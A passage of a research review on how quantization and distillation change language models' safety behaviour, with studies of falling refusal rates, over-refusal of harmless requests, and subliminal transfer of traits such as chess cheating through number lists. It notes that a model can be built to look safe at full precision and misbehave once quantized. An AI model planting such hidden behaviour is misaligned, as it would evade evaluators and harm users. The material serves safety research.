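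Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test cases in C, from single functions to networks with 170,000 weights, and established the right answer to each in advance. They gave eight software verifiers 15 minutes per case. On average, a verifier answered 11% of the cases correctly and 3% wrongly, and reached no conclusion on the rest. CBMC got the most right, 371, but it also reported 121 faults that didn't exist. PeSCo approved ten faulty programs, which is a more dangerous mistake than reporting a fault that doesn't exist.

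ESBMC gave 162 correct answers, the most of any verifier that made no mistakes. Its 2025 version solved 231 cases but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors. Size was the main obstacle. On average, verifiers solved 42% of the cases about a single small layer but under 10% in every category of whole networks. Even a successful proof about C code relies on the compiler being correct, and language models run on GPU kernels that are much more complicated than these test programs.

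Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem. It stores every number as a whole number of equal steps, such as hundredths, and whole numbers have the same sum in any order unless the total grows too large to store. With steps of 1 and enough room to store the totals, 1000 + 4 + 4 − 1000 is 8 in any order. Multiplication still rounds, but the rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a path to practically sound verification.

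*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) identifies another advantage of fixed-point arithmetic. Each bit of a fixed-point sum depends only on the matching bits of the two numbers and a carry, whereas floating-point hardware first has to align the numbers. But a single step size has to suit both very large and very small values. Converting a trained network to fixed point also changes the function it computes, so the proof has to be about the converted network.

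*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) proposes the opposite change, building chips that work with real numbers so that the existing proofs apply directly. The work is still exploratory and targets small embedded devices.

### The networks and properties within reach

Proofs about f have become routine for small networks. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to a tool that Claude Code, an AI programming agent, wrote over two months. Neither result shows that what is proved about f also holds for r. Szász and colleagues caused an earlier verifier from the same family as α,β-CROWN to give wrong results. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that either make no claim about floating-point execution or focus on single inputs.

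The largest network in the competition classifies photographs and has 138 million weights, less than a fiftieth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the others are far smaller. The benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind language models, uses two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 weights each. The benchmark's designers simplified them because transformers are hard to verify. The difficulty of verification doesn't depend on size alone. One contributor tried to verify 60,000 properties of six image classifiers that had been trained with the aim of making them provably robust, and 2,994 attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds.

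Lipschitz certificates can cover larger networks if engineers design the networks for them. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certifies image classifiers with one to two billion weights. Every layer in these networks has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. Ordinary language models have no such restriction. Murray also notes that nearly all certificates of this kind assume exact arithmetic.

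*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that findings about a language model's internal parts hold throughout a small neighbourhood of one input. It works on models the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are very small by current standards. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to put a guaranteed limit on the probability of an unsafe output. It reports that earlier methods for estimating rare behaviour in neural networks lacked such guarantees.

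The competition problem closest to a safety claim about language concerns a filter that should recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights classifies the list. The benchmark's designers drew a box around the lists for several paraphrases of a question, and the verifier tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, or any new paraphrase whose list falls outside the box.

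Proving that a language model is aligned would require a formal statement of alignment as well as a faster verifier. Local robustness means only that nearby inputs get the same answer, so a model that helped with a harmful request and every close variant of it would pass. The verifier needs the property as a formula about inputs and outputs. For the filter, the formula specifies a box of inputs and the label they must all get. Nobody has written such a formula for "the model does what its developers and users intend" in every conversation.

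## Storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization)

Nobody can yet prove that a full-sized language model will refuse harmful requests, so the practical way to check a converted model is to send it such requests and see whether it refuses. Several groups have tested quantized models this way. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) points out that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the models that developers evaluated. Often a third party made the copy with a single command. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4.5 gigabytes in a common 4-bit format.

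### Sixteen levels and a shared scale

Four bits can represent only sixteen different values. A quantizer therefore splits the weights into groups, often of 32 or 64, and gives each group its own sixteen evenly spaced levels, from the group's smallest weight to its largest. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write the rounding as

Q(x) = s · round((x − z) / s) + z

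where s is the step between levels and z, in this example, is the lowest level. Suppose a group contains just four weights: −0.44, −0.12, 0.05 and 0.31. They span 0.75, and sixteen levels have fifteen steps between them, so s is 0.05.

| Weight | (x − z) / s | Stored as | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.44 | 0 | 0 | −0.44 | 0 |
| −0.12 | 6.4 | 6 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| 0.05 | 9.8 | 10 | 0.06 | +0.01 |
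| 0.31 | 15 | 15 | 0.31 | 0 |

The file stores each weight as a whole number from 0 to 15, plus s and z once for the group. If s and z take 16 bits each, a group of 64 takes up 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight, and a group of 32 takes up 5. Smaller groups are worth the extra space because a single large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the −0.44 were −1.19, the step would double to 0.1 and the error on 0.05 would grow from 0.01 to 0.04.

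This plain method is called round-to-nearest. AWQ and GPTQ can produce the same kind of file, but they choose the stored values using calibration text, a small sample run through the network. Such methods usually aim for a small reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between a layer's outputs with the original and the rounded weights. GPTQ may therefore store a value that isn't the nearest level. AWQ rescales the weights before rounding. For example, it could double the 0.05 to 0.10 and halve the input that the weight multiplies, which leaves the product unchanged. The 0.10 then rounds to 0.11, which acts like a weight of 0.055, so the error is half what it was. AWQ builds the halving into a neighbouring layer.

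GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer. It comes in a range of precisions with names such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit after the Q is the approximate number of bits per weight. Kaya's Q4_K_M files, for example, used 5.00 bits per weight. They needed no calibration text.

### Good text, fewer refusals

People who quantize a model often check that it still writes well and assume it is still safe. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with up to about seven billion weights, a range of GGUF precisions, five AWQ builds and six GPTQ builds. Kadadekar ran the same tests of text quality and safety on every combination, and flagged nine builds whose text quality improved or fell by no more than two points while their refusal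 rate dropped by at least ten.

| Model | Format | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
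| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

A team that tested safety only on builds that looked wrong in a quality screen would probably have approved all nine. Seven of them are among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds, and none is a GGUF build at Q4_K_M or above.

It's odd that rounding would improve a model's text by eight points. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in other software, so some of the difference between formats may come from the software rather than the rounding. The size of the falls also depends on how the answers were labelled. Using labels from the main judge, a language model, the largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. These are still very large, and none of the nine builds lost its flag when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers.

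Models have a direction in their activations that is associated with refusing. Checking it would not have exposed the problem, because it barely changed in any AWQ or GPTQ build (cosine similarity with the original above 0.97). The wording of the refusals was a better sign, because builds that refused less also began their refusals in more varied ways. Kadadekar turned this into a score that picked out all nine flagged builds and a tenth borderline one, while rating 23 of the 45 converted builds as low risk. But Kadadekar fitted the score to these same builds, so it would need recalibrating before use elsewhere.

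### Paired comparisons with an 8-bit baseline

Small disturbances change individual answers so easily that one lost refusal is weak evidence that rounding damaged the model. Kaya measured this in Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B before testing any 4-bit build, using greedy decoding so that running the same build twice gave identical text. The 8-bit builds predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the 16-bit originals, but only 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies, respectively, matched the originals word for word. A judge changed its verdict on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts. The verdicts changed in both directions and the changes nearly cancelled, so the overall rates moved by at most 1.2 points.

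Kaya therefore gave both builds the same prompts, looked for a net change in the rate, and used the 8-bit build as a baseline for how much change to expect from a harmless conversion.

One test used 400 jailbreak prompts that Kaya had held back while forming the hypothesis. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits.

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build didn't |
|---|---|---|
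| **Original complied** | 126 | 54 |
| **Original didn't** | 13 | 207 |

Only the 67 prompts on which the builds differed can reveal a shift. If rounding had no net effect, they should split about evenly. They split 54 to 13, and 67 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about once in two million tries. The 8-bit build showed no significant change on the same prompts.

The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5%. It had apparently become more likely to refuse requests in that style without getting better at detecting harm.

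Qwen2.5-3B also became more harmful, but in a different test. Kaya sent 562 harmful requests, forced each reply to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, and checked whether the model carried on. According to the judge, the original continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time and the 4-bit build 24.2%. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which build had produced which, and estimated a much larger shift of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Many replies hit a length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended not to count those. Llama-3.2-3B showed no shift in this test, Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant shift on the jailbreak prompts, and Qwen3-4B showed none in either. An auditor who ran only one of the tests would have missed one of the two shifts.

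### The size of the error and its pattern

These shifts could have two causes. Llama-3.2-3B may tend to refuse more whenever anything, including 4-bit rounding, disturbs its weights. Or the particular errors that rounding made in this build may be responsible. To tell these apart, Kaya built models with artificial errors. The example group from earlier, whose rounding errors were 0, −0.02, +0.01 and 0, shows what this involves.

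| Error added to the weights | Example group becomes | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | −0.44, −0.14, 0.06, 0.31 | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| Half the real error | −0.44, −0.13, 0.055, 0.31 | −5.8 | +2.7 |
| Twice the real error | −0.44, −0.16, 0.07, 0.31 | −17.8 | +10.7 |
| Reversed | −0.44, −0.10, 0.04, 0.31 | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Shuffled within each group (three versions) | e.g. −0.43, −0.12, 0.05, 0.29 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 |
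| Random noise of the same size (three versions) | varies | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 |

The last two columns give the change in compliance in percentage points. If every disturbance made Llama refuse more, the reversed, shuffled and random errors should all have lowered its compliance. The six shuffled and random versions changed compliance by an average of −1.1 points for Llama and +0.4 for Qwen, neither clearly different from zero. Reversing the error reversed the sign of the estimated shift in both models, and scaling the error up or down changed the shift roughly in proportion. So the direction of each shift seems to come mainly from the specific pattern of rounding errors.

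The evidence supports "mainly" but nothing stronger. Neither reversed result is significant alone, although each differs clearly from the result for the real error. There were only six artificial versions per model, and Llama's three shuffled ones averaged −4.8 points, almost half the real shift. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift doesn't depend on the sign of the error.

The build with half the real error is the most worrying for anyone who relies on quality checks, because it predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original (0.005 nats per token worse), yet its rate of compliance with the jailbreak prompts was 5.8 percentage points lower.

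Other formats leave different errors in the same weights, so their effects differed. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M shifted neither model. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, damaged text prediction the most in all three models but left Qwen's behaviour in the forced-start test unchanged. Neither the number of bits nor the loss in text quality predicted which builds would shift. Kaya also measured how far each build's activations moved along the refusal direction, but this didn't reliably predict the shifts either. Because the effect depends on the specific errors, someone can deliberately make a model that looks safe at full precision and misbehaves once quantized.

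### Why the audits disagree

Four other audits widen the range of models and tests. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compares several kinds of ability in one model family. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) includes harmful requests in Korean and Arabic. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) examines the measuring methods themselves. It also summarizes *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), which varies the sampling temperature along with the number format.

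| Audit | Models | What happened at about 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Six, up to 7 billion weights | Large losses of refusals in many AWQ and GPTQ builds, at most 3 points of change in Q4_K_M |
| Kaya | Three, 3 to 4 billion | One model more harmful, one refusing more, one without a significant shift |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Harmful requests fulfilled: 14.7% before, 19.0% with plain 4-bit rounding, 11.0% with AWQ |
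| Al Hakim and colleagues | Three, 7 to 8 billion | Safe answers in English changed by less than 5 points, but fell by up to 16.5 in Arabic |
| Abbas and colleagues | Eight, under 2 billion | Harmful compliance up 2.6 points on average |
| Prasad and Pal | Several | Little effect in most models, and larger effects from temperature |

Part of the disagreement is probably real. If the direction of a shift depends on the specific errors, two builds of the same model can shift in opposite directions, and different models certainly can. In that case, there is no general answer to whether 4-bit quantization makes models less safe.

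The rest comes from how the audits measured safety. Abbas and colleagues describe any automatic detector of refusals with the equation

measured rate = s · π + (1 − c)(1 − π)

where π is the true refusal rate, s is the share of refusals that the detector recognizes, and c is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. If s and c are the same for both builds, a detector that is better than chance can make a shift look smaller but can't invent one. The trouble starts when quantization changes the wording. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests before and after rounding, and the detector has no false alarms. If it recognizes 90% of the original's refusals but only 80% of the rounded model's, the measured rate falls from 54% to 48% although nothing has changed.

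This is plausible. The keyword detector in their own baseline missed every refusal that one model family wrote with a curved apostrophe, because the keyword list used a straight one. After they fixed this, the detector measured a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits. Calibration against human labels reduced the fall to 3.6 points, and only 2.6 points' worth of answers had become harmful. For one model, quantization appeared to raise accuracy on a multiple-choice test by 9.8 points under one scoring rule and lower it by 13.6 points under another.

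Safety tests can also give a false reading when a model stops making sense. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 77.6% of harmful requests at 4 bits, up from 56.7% before quantization. But the share of its answers that were repetitive loops also rose, from 3% to 42%, so some of the apparent compliance may be nonsense. When Al Hakim and colleagues quantized Gemma-7B to 8 bits with a method called SmoothQuant, all its answers were invalid or irrelevant, yet two automatic classifiers counted all of them as harmful.

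Qwen3-4B stayed coherent, but Agnihotri and colleagues report that its abilities survived unevenly, which they call jagged robustness. With plain 4-bit rounding, the model followed explicit instructions about as well as before (82.3% compared with 83.3%), but it went along with 53.7% of deceptive requests, up from 42.7%. They ran each test once on 300 prompts and give no confidence intervals. The rise in deception is 33 prompts, more than chance would usually produce. Fulfilled harmful requests rose by only 13 prompts, which could easily be chance.

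Sampling adds further noise. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's decision flipped on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. An audit that samples one answer per prompt and compares answers one by one will therefore find many differences that rounding did not cause.

Even an 8-bit build can serve as a baseline only after an auditor confirms that its rates match the original's. Kaya's 8-bit builds round only the weights. The popular LLM.int8() method also rounds activations to 8 bits, and Abbas and colleagues found that this made a model's answer to a prompt depend on which other prompts were in the same batch. In six models, rearranging the batches changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of the answers to a multiple-choice test, about as many as the conversion from 16 bits had changed. One of the models, SmolLM2-1.7B, also refused about ten percentage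 points more often under LLM.int8() than at 16 bits, regardless of the order of the prompts.

### Putting safety into the objective

Standard quantization methods are designed to reproduce each layer's outputs or the final probabilities, without giving special weight to refusals. The 2ε rule offers no protection for a near-tie between "Sorry" and "Sure", and these methods give it no more weight than a near-tie between two synonyms.

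Wee and colleagues add a term for safety. Their method needs two reference models: the finished chat model, and the version from before its developers trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Before rounding, it adjusts the scaling and rotation of the weights to minimize

KL(finished‖quantized) − α · KL(early‖quantized)

The left-hand term pulls the quantized model towards the finished one. The subtracted term pushes it away from the early one, and covers only the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the early and finished models. If the early model favours "Sure" after a harmful request and the finished model favours "Sorry", the subtracted term pushes the quantized model away from "Sure".

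They tested it with both weights and activations at 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding only the weights. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.6% on a safety test at full precision, 57.5% with the best existing method and 60.1% with the new one. For Qwen2-7B, the gain over the best existing method was only 0.3 points. The test is multiple-choice, so it mostly measures whether a model can pick out the safe option rather than whether it refuses. One comparison does support the general idea, since the objective with the smallest reconstruction error had the lowest safety score of the four that Wee and colleagues tried on Llama-3.1-8B.

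Al Hakim and colleagues protect individual weights instead. They estimate how sensitive the model's safety and fairness are to each weight, subtract how sensitive its general ability is, and keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits. In their main test they kept 60% of the weights, an average of about 11 bits per weight, so the result isn't really a 4-bit model. Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to 15.2% of the Korean requests at full precision, 9.6% with AWQ, and 66.1% with the protected weights. Keeping more of the original weights should make the model behave more like the original, so it can't easily explain why the rate of safe answers rose 51 points above the original's.

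Other methods change the model on purpose. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) patches a model after quantization. Wee and colleagues say this requires additional curated data. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization to restore safety that a model lost when it was fine-tuned for a new task. It chooses the rounding settings so that harmless requests produce nearly the same activations as before, while activations for harmful requests fall on the harmful side of a boundary that separates the two kinds of request in the original, safety-trained model. With 8-bit rounding, the average share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and its accuracy on the new task hardly changed.

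These repairs may well produce safer models. But a build that refuses much more than the original also differs from it, and may refuse harmless requests too, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama did. The original's test results are then no more accurate for the repaired build than for a damaged one.

### Larger models

Nearly all this evidence comes from small models that anyone can download. The largest model Kadadekar tested had seven billion weights, and the largest in any of these studies, tested by Wee and colleagues, had 13 billion. Many people use far larger models.

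In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven larger models, with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, but they rounded the key-value cache rather than the weights. This cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, so that the server doesn't have to recompute them for each new token, and serving software now commonly stores it with fewer bits. With its cache rounded, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. The precision at which refusals collapsed varied widely between model families, and no number of bits was safe for all of them.

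Some evidence suggests that weight quantization affects larger models less. Al Hakim and colleagues cite a study by Kharinaev and colleagues in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods than smaller ones. Larger models might be more consistent because they have wider margins between refusing and complying, but consistency across methods doesn't rule out a shift that all the methods cause. A paired comparison of a large model with its own 4-bit copy would detect such a shift.

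## Training a smaller model to copy a larger one (distillation)

Distillation copies only the original network's behaviour, unlike quantization, which keeps its layout. A developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large model, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and takes less compute to run.

### Matching probabilities and copying answers

The simplest method is to collect the teacher's answers to many prompts and train the student to produce the same text, which doesn't require access to the teacher's logits. The other main method is to train the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token.

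Training works by reducing a number called the loss. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use a typical loss for probability matching, combined with ordinary training on reference answers:

L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · KL(teacher‖student)

L_CE is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the student gives to the next token of the reference answer. The weight α balances the two terms, and Budathoki and colleagues set it to 0.5. Suppose only three tokens could begin the answer to a harmful request:

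| Token | Teacher | Student | Teacher × ln(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.236 |
| "Sure" | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.139 |
| "Well" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **KL divergence** | | | **0.097** |

If the reference answer begins with "Sorry", L_CE is −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.693, and the loss is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.5 × 0.097 ≈ 0.395. L_CE would fall to zero if the student always output "Sorry", but the KL divergence falls to zero only if the student outputs "Sure" 20% of the time, as the teacher does. A single written answer doesn't show that 20%, so a student trained on written answers could learn it only from many answers to similar prompts.

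Probability matching also needs text on which to compare the two models. In off-policy distillation, the teacher generates this text. In on-policy distillation, the student generates it and the teacher computes its own probabilities at each token, so training can correct mistakes that the teacher would never have made.

### Does a student implement its teacher?

On Chalmers's account, a student model doesn't implement its teacher, because a student with three billion weights can't have a separate part for each weight of a teacher with eight billion. Even a student of the same size has different weights, so it is a new abstract model.

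A weaker claim is that the student computes roughly the same function. Under Horsman and colleagues' definition, this could be true within some tolerance and for some domain of inputs. But training gives a reason to believe it only for the kinds of text in the training set. The gap between 0.7 and 0.5 in the example adds to the loss only if that set contains harmful requests. If it doesn't, the loss can reach its minimum even if the student answers such requests quite differently from the teacher.

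A good training score can be misleading even on familiar text. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes one student that came to behave much like its teacher, and another that learned to produce text the teacher rated highly without learning to reason like the teacher. The second student's output had collapsed into a narrow range of pathological behaviours.

A student can match its teacher's outputs without matching its internals, and this can affect safety when someone trains the student further. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small teacher only on English, then distilled it into two students, one that already knew Korean and one with random weights. Both students learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly in both languages. When the researchers then trained all three models on Korean, the student that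 had once known it relearned it quickly, while the other learned about as slowly as the teacher. If the skill had been dangerous, the two students would have looked equally safe until someone fine-tuned them.

### Losing refusals on harmless data

Developers often start with a student that already refuses harmful requests and use distillation to make it better at ordinary tasks. Budathoki and colleagues tested how this affects the student's refusals. They used three teachers with seven to nine billion weights, a smaller student from the same family as each, and about 15,000 harmless instructions. They trained each student once with its chat template, which adds the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and once on plain text. All the safety tests used the chat template, as a deployed chat model would.

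The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, in percent, on the two tests with the largest changes.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
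| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Every student became less safe with the chat template, although nothing in the training data was harmful. The students also followed ordinary instructions better, so a developer who measured only usefulness would have seen an improvement.

Some of this damage occurs even without a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data with the chat template raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure to 53.2%, slightly more than distillation did. But it raised Llama's HarmBench figure only to 22.5%, compared with 39.8% for distillation, so the teacher's probabilities can add to the damage.

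Budathoki and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the student's template, but a match between the teacher's and student's formats explains their figures at least as well. When only the teacher or only the student used the template, no figure for Llama or Gemma rose by more than 2.3 points. The large losses occurred only when both models used the same format, which for Llama included plain text.

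With the chat template, the refusal direction in the students' activations also moved far from its original position (cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.75). On plain text it barely moved (at least 0.97), yet the plain-text Llama student became 17.6 points worse on HarmBench. As with Kadadekar's quantized models, an unchanged refusal direction is poor evidence of safety.

Jahan and Sun (2025) report a similar result in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They trained a student model on a medical model's harmless answers. The student learned much of the teacher's skill but not its safety, and it gave more unsafe answers than either the teacher or the student before this training.

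Also distilling answers to harmful requests, even from the safest teacher available, may not fix this. Pathmanathan and Huang tried it in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), with seven teachers and six students. The teachers wrote out their reasoning about safety rules before answering, and a classifier filtered the results. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, but their students weren't reliably safer.

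Pathmanathan and Huang trace the students' remaining failures to the models they were before distillation. When a student gave an unsafe answer, its activations tended to be closer to those of its earlier model. They therefore generated eight answers to each prompt and picked the one whose activations were least like the earlier model's. On average this cut the rate of successful attacks by between 28% and 35% on three tests. The old behaviour had apparently persisted despite the new reasoning, and no test of the teacher could have revealed it.

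Distillation can also improve one kind of safety while damaging another. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models leaked private information in 49.7% of cases under one attack, compared with 96.5% for ordinary chat models. But they refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, while the ordinary models refused 0.52%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

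In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a student can pick up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Instruct a teacher to love owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, it might answer 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
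3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. Train a student on the remaining lists, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "owl". Cloud and colleagues found that this transfer occurred when teacher and student came from the same starting model, but not, for example, when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. They also gave a theoretical reason why a shared starting model should matter.

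We can illustrate the idea with a model that has only two weights, a and b, and outputs a·x1 + b·x2. Suppose fine-tuning moved the teacher from a = 1, b = 1 to a = 3, b = 2. We train two students to match the teacher on the input (1, 1), where the teacher outputs 5. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a and b by equal amounts here because both inputs are 1. We then test the students on (1, 0), an input neither saw in training, where the teacher outputs 3.

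| Student | Weights before | Weights after | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 2.5, b = 2.5 | Moves from 1 to 2.5, towards the teacher's 3 |
| Different start | a = 4, b = −1 | a = 5, b = 0 | Moves from 4 to 5, away from the teacher's 3 |

Both students now match the teacher exactly on the training input, but only the one with the shared start also moved towards the teacher on the other input. In a language model, the number lists correspond to (1, 1) and the question about animals to (1, 0). The argument needs further conditions to hold for real networks, and it doesn't rule out that students with a different start could pick up a trait.

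Later experiments show that some students pick up a teacher's preference even when the two models started out different. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students on number lists from teachers that favoured a particular animal. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the animal more than every control student. When teacher and student shared a starting model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points in those runs. When the models differed in both initial weights and training data order, 19% succeeded, with a median rise of 0.8 points. When they had different architectures, 14% succeeded, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

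When the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, starting from the same model as the teacher mattered less. With this training, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the teacher assigns probabilities to animal names even when the text mentions no animals. In a version of the loss that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the animal names greatly reduced transfer between copies of the same model but didn't eliminate it.

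Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a direction in the activations that is partly specific to one model, which would explain why transfer is usually weaker between different models. But in all eight comparisons in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), students that started from a different model than their teacher picked up at least as much of the trait as students that started from the same one. The proposed reason is that separately trained models come to arrange related tokens in similar ways. In these experiments, an auditor could not have ruled out transfer by checking that the student and teacher had different starting models.

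Students can also pick up more worrying traits than a love of owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat in a chess game that it could win only by cheating. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model they started from. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, and never for prompts with a man's name or no name. An auditor whose tests included no women's names would have missed this behaviour.

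### How much of a fault transfers

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured the transfer of something closer to a real safety failure. They weakened a teacher's refusals by shifting its activations away from the refusal direction, and collected its answers to about 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on those answers. A control student trained on the unmodified teacher's answers to the same prompts. They define the transfer ratio as

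τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

where each rate is the share of 100 jailbreak prompts that produced an unsafe answer. If τ is 0, none of the fault passed over, and if it is 1, all of it did.

| Model | Weakened teacher | Student | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
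| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

For example, the original Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 4% of the prompts and the control student to 6%, so the value in the bottom row is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) ≈ 0.61. Llama's students stayed fairly safe until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while Qwen's became steadily less safe.

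These figures come from copies of the same model and one automatic judge. König and colleagues also trained no students from teachers disturbed in a random direction, so some of the effect may come from the disturbance itself rather than the loss of refusals. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were degenerate, which makes the 0.32 less reliable than the 0.25.

The training method also affects how much transfers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model with less computation, trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. Feng and colleagues found that it transferred more of a hidden trait than training all the weights did. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest possible LoRA addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of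 the time, compared with 3% for a student that could change all its weights. More training data also increased the transfer, so a student's safety depends on choices that developers normally make based on cost.

### Distilling safety on purpose

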